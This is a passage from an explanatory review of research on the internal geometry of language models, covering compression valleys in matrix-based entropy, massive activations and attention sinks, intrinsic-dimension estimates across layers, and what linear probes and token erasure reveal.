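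They suggest that the fall reflects an information bottleneck, in which a model predicting the next item drops details from further back in the sequence at mid-depth and then expands the relevant features again. BERT sees the whole text at once, so it has less need to discard anything. Skean, Arefin and colleagues also suggested in an earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), that stronger compression helps Llama 3 8B focus on what a task requires, since its lower-entropy layers tended to score better on exam questions.

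Mamba also learns by predicting the next token but doesn't show a deep valley, so autoregressive training alone isn't enough to produce one. The image result depends on a single autoregressive model, which differs from the other four in more than its training objective. Skean and colleagues leave the underlying cause to future research.

They also changed the prompts given to Pythia-410M. As they replaced more tokens with repeats of others in the same prompt, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. Random tokens raised it, mostly in the first few layers. So the middle layers' entropy depends partly on the text. But a prompt with many repeats has less variety to begin with, so the drop isn't evidence that the model extracts concepts.

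The 2024 paper also reports that in some middle layers of transformers, the entropies of different prompts formed two separate groups, most clearly for a set of medical conversations. Prompt length, semantic complexity and overlap with the training data did not account for the split, and the paper leaves it unexplained.

### One very long vector

A single long vector was enough to lower the entropy in the two-token example. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that this happens in real models, where massive activations make the first token's vector far longer than the others. Mingjie Sun et al. (2024) called an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Small models show the same pattern at values below these thresholds.

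Massive activations usually occur alongside attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so some position must receive weight even when none has information the head can use. The first token suits this because every later position can attend to it, and copying from it tends to add almost nothing to the head's output.

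Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a long first vector forces the entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is 0 if the other vectors are all at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line as it. The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest possible sum of the squares of the vectors' projections onto a single direction. In the direction of $x_0$, the first vector contributes $M$ to this sum and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M + \alpha R$.

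This implies a limit on the entropy. With $c = M/R$, the widest direction has a share of at least $p = (c + \alpha)/(c + 1)$. The entropy is highest if the remainder is spread evenly over the other $r - 1$ directions, where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values:

$$H(X) \le -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + (1-p)\log_2(r-1)$$

Suppose a prompt has a first token of length 1,000 followed by 99 tokens of length 1. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99. Even if $\alpha$ is 0, $p$ is 0.9999. With 100 nonzero singular values, the entropy is at most 0.0021 bits, while the maximum possible for 100 tokens is 6.64 bits.

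The next table compares two extreme prompts. The 99 tokens after the first are all at right angles to each other in one prompt and identical in the other. In both prompts, they are at right angles to the first token.

| Length of the first vector | Entropy with 99 unrelated tokens | Entropy with 99 identical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 4.30 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 100 | 0.14 bits | 0.08 bits |
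| 1,000 | 0.0021 bits | 0.0015 bits |

When the first vector has length 1, the entropy differs clearly between the two prompts. It is practically zero for both when the length is 1,000, and it would hardly change whether the 99 tokens encoded their exact spelling, an abstract summary or random noise.

The long vector cannot hold a summary of the text either. In a decoder-only transformer, the first position attends only to itself, so its vector depends only on the first token. If every prompt opens with the same marker, the longest vector in the layer is the same for every prompt and contains no information about the text that follows.

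A theorem by Skean and colleagues connects low entropy within prompts to less variety between prompts. It assumes that every token vector has length 1, in which case very low entropy means that the tokens have nearly the same direction. A massive activation violates this assumption.

### Measuring the effect and removing it

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy and the length of the first token's vector across the layers of six models, using 7,500 mathematics word problems. The entropy fell at the same layer where the vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. They standardized both curves and found that their layer-to-layer changes had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between models. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so the length hardly changes between layers.

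The pattern was similar for code, web text and harder mathematics problems. It also appeared in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though the evidence for these comes from only one prompt. In Pythia-410M, the entropy limit nearly matched the measured entropy in the layers with a massive activation. Both values are close to zero there, so the match shows that the first token dominates but reveals little about how the other tokens are arranged.

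A correlation this strong is unsurprising, since the first token is one of the vectors from which the entropy is calculated. The ablations are more informative. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of becoming at least a hundred times longer. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The share of heads that gave the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3 fell from 85–100% to zero.

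In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage. Removing one stage weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. In some models, attention sinks persisted after the compression disappeared.

It is unclear how much compression remains after the ablation because the units of entropy are unclear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the Llama values in bits, but elsewhere they describe their plotted entropy as normalized, which usually means divided by its maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits amounts to about 1.4 effective directions, so the tokens would still be strongly compressed. Half of the maximum for 100 tokens would be 10 effective directions. In either case, the ablation removes the deep fall in entropy, so the massive activation causes the valley in these models. The ablation does not rule out a weaker form of compression among the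 remaining tokens.

Removing the attention sink also changes the vectors of the later tokens, because the heads put their weight elsewhere. A cleaner test would leave the model intact and drop the first token only when calculating the entropy. Neither Skean and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report this calculation.

### What remains without the long vector

Two other measurements suggest what such a test would find. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts how many principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance at each layer. In models with very large activations at mid-depth, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components are enough there. In Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it takes hundreds at every depth.

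This seems to contradict the massive activation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found throughout Llama 3 8B. But the largest values that *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports for that model are only 30 to 40, so its sample probably left out the token with the massive activation. If so, the remaining vectors in Llama spread over hundreds of directions and have no comparable valley.

This fits Delisle and Tan's earlier finding that leaving out the first token removes the dominant direction in a Llama model but not in a Qwen model. Massive activations can also occur at punctuation marks and other delimiters, so leaving out the first token may not remove all of them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues expect their argument to extend to several long vectors, in which case there would be at most as many effective directions as there are long vectors.

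Neither measurement directly tests the fall in entropy at mid-depth, because both pool vectors from many texts, while that entropy is computed from the tokens of a single prompt.

The other way to take out the effect of length is to normalize every vector. Transformers already do this internally. Before each attention step and each MLP, most current models apply a normalization called RMSNorm, which rescales the vector at each position to a fixed length:

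$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the formula omits a learned scaling of each coordinate. After this step, all 100 token vectors in the example have the same length. The entropy goes back to 6.64 bits if the other 99 vectors are unrelated, or to 0.08 bits if they are identical. The next layer's attention heads and MLP work on these rescaled vectors. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the next layer's computation therefore depends much more on a vector's direction than on its length.

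Skean and colleagues came close to testing this when they measured entropy after each component within a layer. They found only mild compression at the normalization step before attention and in the raw outputs of attention and the MLP. Entropy dropped markedly only after those outputs were added to the residual stream, which they interpreted as the residual stream filtering out noise. However, a massive activation would produce the same pattern, because it stays in the residual stream while most layers add only small amounts to it. If that is the cause, entropy falls much less in the normalized vectors that the next layer uses than in the residual stream itself.

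### Where massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest values in the residual stream through several Llama and Qwen models. Each layer counts as two blocks, attention and MLP. One or two early blocks add the large values, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The values persist in between because the blocks there typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates. The table gives the positions of the adding and cancelling blocks as a percentage of all blocks.

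| Model | Massive activation appears | Massive activation is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14–18% | 96–98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10% | 94–99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 97–100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18% | 99% |

The MLP produces most of the effect. In Llama 2 7B, its output for an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized vector, $s$ is a particular direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. The squared length of $h$ is $d$, which is 4,096 in this model, so the average value of $(s \cdot h)^2$ over random directions is 1. If a token's vector points exactly along $s$, the value is 4,096. A modest difference in direction thus becomes an enormous difference in size. The direction $s$ is almost the same for all the affected coordinates, which explains why they become large together and keep nearly fixed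 ratios.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. At that layer, the normalization before the MLP gives the first token a much larger output than the other tokens, and the MLP then amplifies it. From layer 7 on, the first token's vector has nearly the same direction across prompts from different tasks, even though this model's prompts don't begin with a special marker.

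Gemma 7B has the same imbalance for a different reason. Its token vectors are very long from the start, and the early layers shorten all but the first. In Pythia, the massive activation, the valley and the attention sinks emerge together at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, according to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues.

Chance seems to determine which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found that no two shared any of their three largest coordinates. The direction that largely determines the entropy is therefore unlikely to represent any particular concept.

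They also offer an explanation for why the values become so large. During training, the first token accumulates gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, from all the later positions that attend to it. Normalization divides these gradients by the vector's length, so a long vector limits their effect. In a model with 51 million parameters, removing individual large coordinates changed the gradient roughly as expected under this explanation. The peak size also varied approximately with the inverse square root of weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights, so four times as much decay roughly halved the peak. If this explanation is right, the massive activation is large mostly because of how training works, and the finished model may not use that size to store information.

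Larger models have deeper entropy valleys. Skean and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at distilling relevant features. But McClendon and colleagues found that larger Pythia models also have massive activations that are larger relative to their typical activations, which could deepen the valley without any improvement in distillation.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

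Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go beyond the theorem and propose Mix-Compress-Refine, a general theory of how language models use their depth. In the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads broadly and tokens exchange information, though in some models this phase lasts only one layer. From 20% to 85% of the depth, the massive activation compresses the representations, and attention sinks limit further mixing. In the last 15%, the vectors become similar in length again, and many attention heads attend to specific nearby positions to refine the prediction of the next token.

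In this theory, the entropy recovers because the tokens' vectors become more equal in length. The first token's vector stays about the same length or shrinks, while the other tokens' vectors start growing between 40% and 60% of the way through the model. The first token's vector goes from over 1,000 times as long as the others to less than 10 times. This change in length is different from the expansion in the bottleneck account, where the model unpacks concepts into words, though both could happen in the same layers.

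The start of the valley is even harder to reconcile with a gradual build-up of concepts. The entropy falls within one or a few layers, at the same depth in a given model whatever the text. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activation arises in the first layer, when each token has been through only one round of attention. A model could hardly have turned words into abstract concepts by then. If concepts form gradually, they do so over the many layers that follow, where the entropy stays low and so can't be used to tell when they appear.

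Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues allow for such a delay. They note that the model's running guesses on multiple-choice questions barely improve until about halfway through the layers, and suggest that the MLPs need time to process the compressed signal. The theory is therefore compatible with a gradual build-up, but the fall in entropy then marks, at most, the start of a phase in which concepts could form.

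The theorem proves only that one sufficiently long vector makes the entropy low. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also claim that in the compressed phase "a few dominant directions preserve high-level context while discarding redundancies". Their main evidence is that simple classifiers and text-embedding tasks get their best results from layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where the entropy is low. But middle layers also give the best results in Mamba, whose entropy hardly dips, so low entropy and good performance need not be connected.

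A more basic problem with the claim is that the dominant direction in the middle layers is essentially that of the first token's vector, which is nearly the same for every text and so cannot preserve the context of any particular one. The high-level content must therefore lie mostly in the small remainder of the variance, and the theorem does not limit how compact or abstract that remainder is.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible: attention sinks could protect the content of later tokens by stopping heads from mixing them too much, with low entropy as a by-product. This fits Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding that the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varies from text to text, while mixing in the early layers does not. The massive activation would then help form concepts, though the compressed geometry itself would not be responsible for them.

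Models do seem to rely on the first token's vector. When Shi, Wang and colleagues zeroed the first token's input to attention from layer 7 onwards in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with that input already zeroed, it scored 62.2, so the model can largely learn to do without the vector. Neither result concerns the entropy directly, because zeroing the input to attention leaves the massive activation in the residual stream.

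Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether massive activations are avoidable. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their output. The massive activation at the first token formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation larger. The paper concludes that massive activations probably have a function. Sun and colleagues, however, suppressed them by changing the normalization, and found that attention sinks could remain and that the models predicted text as well as before. Both findings can be true if massive activations serve a function that a different design makes unnecessary.

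The second result matters more for the bottleneck account. Removing the massive activation removes the known cause of the deep valley, so good next-token prediction does not seem to require the valley. Sun and colleagues did not test whether their altered models form the same abstract concepts.

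## How many dimensions the middle layers use

One very long vector can determine the matrix-based entropy of a whole layer, but it has almost no effect on intrinsic dimension, which researchers estimate from the distances between neighbouring vectors. In most language models measured so far, intrinsic dimension peaks in the first half of the layers and then falls, whereas the bottleneck account predicts that it is lowest in the middle.

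### Estimating dimension from distances

Suppose someone scatters points over a sheet of paper and bends it into half a cylinder. The points now vary in three directions, but their intrinsic dimension is still two, because two numbers, the height and the distance along the curve, are enough to locate any point.

Distances between neighbours reveal this without any knowledge of the sheet's shape. Close up, the sheet looks flat. If a point's second-nearest neighbour is 2 cm away, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that 2 cm circle. The inner circle with a radius of 1 cm has a quarter of the area, so for one point in four, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first. On a wire this would be true of half the points, and in a solid block of one in eight. In general, for distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the first and second neighbour,

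$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} \ge \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{r_2(i)}{r_1(i)}\right]^{-1}$$

The second formula is one version of TwoNN, an estimator that Facco et al. introduced in 2017. On the sheet, the average logarithm is 0.5, which gives a dimension of 2. In 50 dimensions, the average is 0.02, so the second neighbour is typically about 2% farther away than the first.

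The estimate depends on how far apart the neighbours used to compute it are. If points lie up to a millimetre off a bent sheet of paper, neighbours less than a millimetre apart seem to fill three dimensions, while the bend affects estimates from neighbours many centimetres apart. GRIDE, an extension by Denti et al. (2022), compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, so researchers can vary $k$ and look for a range in which the estimate is stable.

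Estimators such as TwoNN underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and a related method on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, and the error grew drastically as the dimension rose.

### A peak before the middle

The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). They measured versions of OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. From each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixture of sources), they took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens and divided them into five sets of 10,000. For each sequence, they used the vector of its last token, the only one that can draw on the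 whole sequence. They applied GRIDE to each layer, usually with $k$ around 32. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the curves.

The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, they had a peak that started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or from about 20% to 60% of the way through the model. In OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the end, which was lower than the main one except in OLMo.

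When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The peak therefore depends on both what the model has learned and the structure of the text.

The peak in dimension also coincided with a change in what small nonlinear probes could recover. Their accuracy at judging a sentence's length or detecting particular words dropped around the start of the peak. Their accuracy at recognizing ungrammatical sentences, incoherent sentences and events in an implausible order came close to its maximum within the peak and stayed roughly level afterwards. The accuracy of simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments followed the same pattern. In most of the models, dimension and probe accuracy might each depend on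 depth for separate reasons. OPT is better evidence that the two are related, because its peak and the changes in its probe results both came later. However, accuracy at detecting particular words tended to recover after the peak, so the models had not lost this information.

Models whose peak started earlier tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65. A higher peak also went with a lower error, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance. The 15 combinations come from only five models, so neither result is strong evidence.

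### Which texts are neighbours

Two layers can have the same dimension and still arrange texts quite differently. Cheng and colleagues compared arrangements with information imbalance, a measure that Glielmo et al. proposed in 2022. For each text $i$, it takes the nearest neighbour $j$ in one space, $A$, and finds how $j$ ranks among the neighbours of $i$ in another space, $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i} r^B_{ij}$$

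With 10,000 texts, if the nearest neighbours in $A$ have an average rank of 50 in $B$, the imbalance is 0.01, and $A$ predicts the neighbourhoods of $B$ well. If their ranks in $B$ are random, they average about 5,000 and the imbalance is 1.

The two directions can give different results. For example, let $A$ be the position of cities on a map and $B$ their latitude alone. Cities close together on the map have similar latitudes, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is low. But cities with similar latitudes can be far apart, as Madrid and New York are, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is higher.

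The imbalance from each layer to the first was high around the peak in dimension, meaning that texts that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a move from the input to higher-level information. In this experiment, though, the first layer contains little besides the identity of the last token, because attention has brought in little of the rest of the text by then. A high imbalance could therefore mean that the model has formed an abstract summary, or that it has added details of the preceding words.

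Texts can still be grouped by their last word well into the model. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia passages that each ended in a noun. In the early and middle layers, almost all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun, as long as the sample contained enough such passages. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% when the sample contained many different nouns. The dimension of this model's representations also peaks around the middle, so a high-dimensional layer can keep texts grouped by a particular word. An abstract concept in the sense used here would also have to bring synonyms together, which neither study tested.

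Cheng and colleagues found that the layers at the peak predicted the neighbourhoods of fewer later layers than the layers on either side did. Between two different models, the imbalance was often below 0.1 where their peaks overlapped. The neighbourhoods of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest peaks, predicted those of the other models better than the other models' neighbourhoods predicted theirs. Different models thus arrange the same texts similarly in these layers. Some layers outside the peaks matched just as well, so this similarity does not require a high dimension.

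### The valley after the peak

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) linked meaning to the low-dimensional layers that follow the peak in dimension. Most of their evidence comes from models of proteins and images. They averaged the vectors over each sequence, estimated the dimension with TwoNN, and checked how many of a sequence's nearest neighbours shared its label.

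The protein models, ESM-2, learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Their dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, depending on the size of the model. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the depth, and rose again before the output. In the layers where the dimension stayed low, about 80% of a protein's neighbours were distant relatives with a similar structure, compared with 40% in the last layer. In the largest version of Image GPT, which predicts images piece by piece, the dimension fell from 32 to 22 at around 40% of the depth. At that depth, 35% of an image's neighbours were in the same category as the image, the highest share in any layer.

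Valeriani and colleagues compared these models to autoencoders that encode the data in a compact, abstract form and then decode it. This is close to the bottleneck account, although the compact form comes after an expansion. They ran only one preliminary test on language, using Llama 2 70B and sentences labelled by sentiment. Across the layers, the dimension had three peaks and two minima. Sentences with nearby representations shared a sentiment most often at the first minimum, 30% of the way through the layers.

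The two teams summarized texts differently, but this probably explains little of the conflict. Valeriani and colleagues tested averaging on an image network and found that it lowered the dimension without changing the general shape of the curve. The conflict more likely arises because the two teams looked for meaning in different ways. A probe can find a property that has little influence on which texts are neighbours.

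Suppose a layer represents sentiment with one coordinate, which is 0.5 for positive texts and −0.5 for negative ones, and represents 49 other properties with independent coordinates that each have a variance of 1. A linear probe can read the sentiment perfectly. But among 10,000 texts, a text's nearest neighbour has the same sentiment less than 60% of the time, because the other coordinates contribute much more to the distance between texts. If a later layer shrinks 45 of those coordinates to almost nothing, the dimension falls from 49 to 4 and the nearest neighbour nearly always has the same sentiment, while the probe's score stays at 100%.

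The peak could therefore be where meaning first becomes readable, and the valley where meaning most affects the distances between texts. Probe accuracy stays high after the peak, which fits this interpretation. In that case, contraction would make some properties more prominent without creating the ability to represent them. Applying both measures to the same vectors from a language model would test this directly.

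### One prompt or many

The peak in dimension overlaps with the layers where matrix-based entropy is low, even in some of the same models. The compression valley appears in entropy calculated from the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt, while Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension from the last-token vectors of many prompts. Later studies calculated entropy from the last tokens of many prompts and estimated dimension from all the tokens of one prompt.

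Schulte and Rügamer calculated entropy and the GRIDE dimension on the same activations, the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They subtracted the average vector first but otherwise used the same kind of entropy as the work on the valley. Entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell again in the later ones, in a curve very similar to that of the GRIDE dimension. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) reports a linear relation between intrinsic dimension and a different estimate of entropy.

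In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues estimated the dimension of each of 2,244 prompts from the Pile separately, using its first 1,024 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers.

| Vectors | Matrix-based entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
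|---|---|---|
| All tokens of one prompt | Skean and colleagues, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues: falls in the middle | Viswanathan and colleagues: peaks in the early to middle layers |
| Last tokens of many prompts | Schulte and Rügamer: rises early and falls later | Cheng and colleagues, Schulte and Rügamer: rises early and falls later |

The valley appears only in the combination that a single massive activation can dominate. A sample of last tokens normally leaves out the first position, where these activations usually occur. When a sample does include that position, one distant vector out of 1,024 barely changes the distances between the others. The table is further evidence that the compression valley reflects the massive activation rather than a general loss of dimensions.

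The choice between one prompt and many also explains why shuffling raised the dimension within a prompt but lowered it across prompts. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which limits how they differ, and shuffling weakens this constraint. Across prompts, coherent texts can differ in many aspects of their meaning. Shuffled texts give the model little meaning to combine, so their last-token vectors probably vary in fewer ways.

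Prediction error shows a similar reversal. Viswanathan and colleagues found a higher dimension in prompts that a model predicts less well, whereas Cheng and colleagues found higher peaks in models that predict better. These results do not conflict, because the first compares prompts and the second compares models. No fixed rule links dimension to the uncertainty of a prediction. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) gives counterexamples in which the uncertainty changes while the dimension stays the same. For instance, a different unembedding matrix can change the prediction without changing any of the vectors.

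Research on generated reasoning uses a different set of vectors. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026), a model writes up to 15,000 tokens in response to a prompt, and the vectors from each step form one cloud per layer. A low dimension for that cloud would mean that a single line of reasoning varies in few ways, but the model could still need many dimensions to tell different problems apart. The meaning of any reported drop in dimension in the middle layers, including the one reported by Zhang et al. (2026), therefore depends on which vectors were measured.

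### Linear dimension and the choice of scale

A model's vectors can have a low intrinsic dimension and still spread across many directions, as a two-dimensional sheet does when it is folded many times in a higher-dimensional space. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both properties on the same last-token vectors. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was around ten regardless of model size. Covering 99% of the variance took on the order of a thousand principal components, and this number grew in proportion to the model's width.

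The two numbers also depended on different properties of the text. Lee and colleagues generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 open positions, each filled from a separate list of 50 words. In one set, they chose all 12 words independently. In others, they tied neighbouring positions, which left six, four or three independent choices. They also shuffled the words within each sentence to remove its meaning but keep its vocabulary. In trained models, intrinsic dimension reflected the number of independent choices in meaningful sentences, while linear dimension reflected the variety of word combinations even in shuffled ones. This supports the link between intrinsic dimension and meaning, at least for artificial sentences.

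In Pythia, intrinsic dimension changed abruptly at around training step 1,000, when the model's scores on language tests began to improve. Massive activations also appeared around then, so we can't tell from the timing which of these changes matters for the improvement.

The estimated dimension also depends on how often the same word appears in the sample. Osman and colleagues initially found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but their sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

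They explain this by counting how often each noun occurs. With 10,000 passages and 25 nouns, each noun occurs 400 times. If the estimator uses neighbours only up to the 128th, all of them can end in the same noun, and the dimension describes how that noun varies with its context. With 1,000 nouns, each occurs only ten times, so most neighbours must end in other nouns, and the dimension describes how nouns differ from one another. For $N$ passages and a farthest neighbour of rank $k$, the change from the first case to the second begins at $N/k$ different nouns, which is about 78 here. Osman and colleagues confirmed the formula in eight models.

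The peak around the middle appeared on both sides of this change, so it does not depend on a particular scale. A sharp second peak near the output appeared only around the change itself, and they consider it an artefact. The same artefact might account for part of the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues left unexplained. Cheng and colleagues used sequences that ended in arbitrary tokens, so sequences ending in a common word probably had neighbours that ended in the same word, while those ending in a rare word did not.

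### Whether the dimension can really rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that none of these curves track true intrinsic dimension. For bounded inputs, a transformer layer can increase the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor. Such a map cannot spread a line out into a surface, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, although the estimates do. For text, they also argue that the true dimension is zero because all possible prompts of finite length form a countable set.

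The first argument does not fully apply to the language results because, like the data processing inequality, it concerns a whole layer rather than the last token's vector alone. If two tokens each vary along one coordinate, the last token's vector starts with one dimension and can have two once it also contains information from the other token. The second argument does apply, so the estimates describe how the vectors are spread at the distances the estimator uses, not their literal number of dimensions.

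A thin slab, 30 cm wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, shows why this can still be useful. At distances of a few centimetres, points inside it seem to lie on a two-dimensional sheet. If the next layer stretches the thickness to 30 cm, the points seem to fill three dimensions, although the slab was always three-dimensional. Similarly, a rising estimate in a language model could mean that existing differences between texts have become large enough to affect which texts are neighbours.

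Schulte and Rügamer find that distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers. If distances of 1 and 2 both grow by 10, for example, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.09, and the estimated dimension rises. They attribute the growth in distances to the vectors getting longer. But doubling the length of every vector would leave the ratios unchanged, so length alone cannot produce the peak. The accompanying rise in entropy suggests that variance also spreads over more directions.

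On this interpretation, texts differ greatly in many ways at once around the peak, and fewer of these differences dominate later. This contradicts the version of the bottleneck account in which abstract concepts first appear in a low-dimensional code, but a later contraction could still make some of those concepts more prominent. All of this evidence is correlational. Cheng and colleagues propose removing some layers and restricting the dimension of others to test whether language processing depends on the high-dimensional phase.

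## What can be read from each layer

Meaning can become easier to read from the middle layers without a lasting loss of information about the exact token. Cheng and colleagues found that the token became harder to read as meaning became easier to read at the start of their peak in dimension, but word detection later tended to recover while the scores for meaning stayed high. Newer measurements of wording and meaning in the same models fit a trade-off between the two even less well.

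### What a probe can show

A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a direction $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and picks the answer with the highest score for the activation vector $x$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train only the probe's directions and offsets, usually separately for each layer. If the probe does well on new examples, flat boundaries separate the answers in that layer's activation space.

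A low score doesn't mean that the information is missing, as the earlier example with the coordinates $(a, a \times w)$ showed.

A high probe score doesn't mean that the model uses the information. Suppose a probe reads sentiment perfectly from a single coordinate, but every later matrix multiplies that coordinate by zero. The coordinate then has no effect on the output. Similarly, Fedzechkina and colleagues could read the colours of background objects, but the model may not have used those colours, since the question it was given wasn't about those objects.

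A high probe score does not prove that a layer represents an abstract concept. A probe for sentiment can do fairly well by adding up evidence from individual words such as "terrible" and "delightful", which are already in the embeddings before the first layer. Changes in the score from layer to layer are therefore more informative than the score at any one layer.

Researchers have to change the activation and watch the output to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) combines reading with this kind of test. Its method proposes concepts for a vector and gives each one its own direction. It then replaces that direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the concept's label.

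### How tokens become words

The identity of some tokens becomes harder to read well before the middle layers. The tokenizer of Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to such pieces, using linear probes trained on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Separate probes used the vector at one position to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it.

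Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text, then tested them on factual prompts that the models answered correctly (5,063 for Llama 2). The probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at "Star" or other kinds of token. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call this drop erasure and suggest that it occurs when a model replaces the pieces of a word or name with a single unit of meaning.

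They turned this into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s_{t,i}\;\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here a probe at position $t$ predicts the token $i$ places away, and $\delta(t,i)$ is how much the probability it gives the correct token drops from layer 1 to layer 9 of 32. The sign $s_{t,i}$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it is outside. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become harder to read from positions within it while the text before it does not.

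The highest-scoring sequences in Llama 2 included "excursion", "processing elements" and a row of 72 equals signs. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences the method found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% in Llama 3, whose larger vocabulary splits fewer words. The method also found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. Although the drop is clear on average, it is an unreliable sign that a model treats a particular sequence as a unit.

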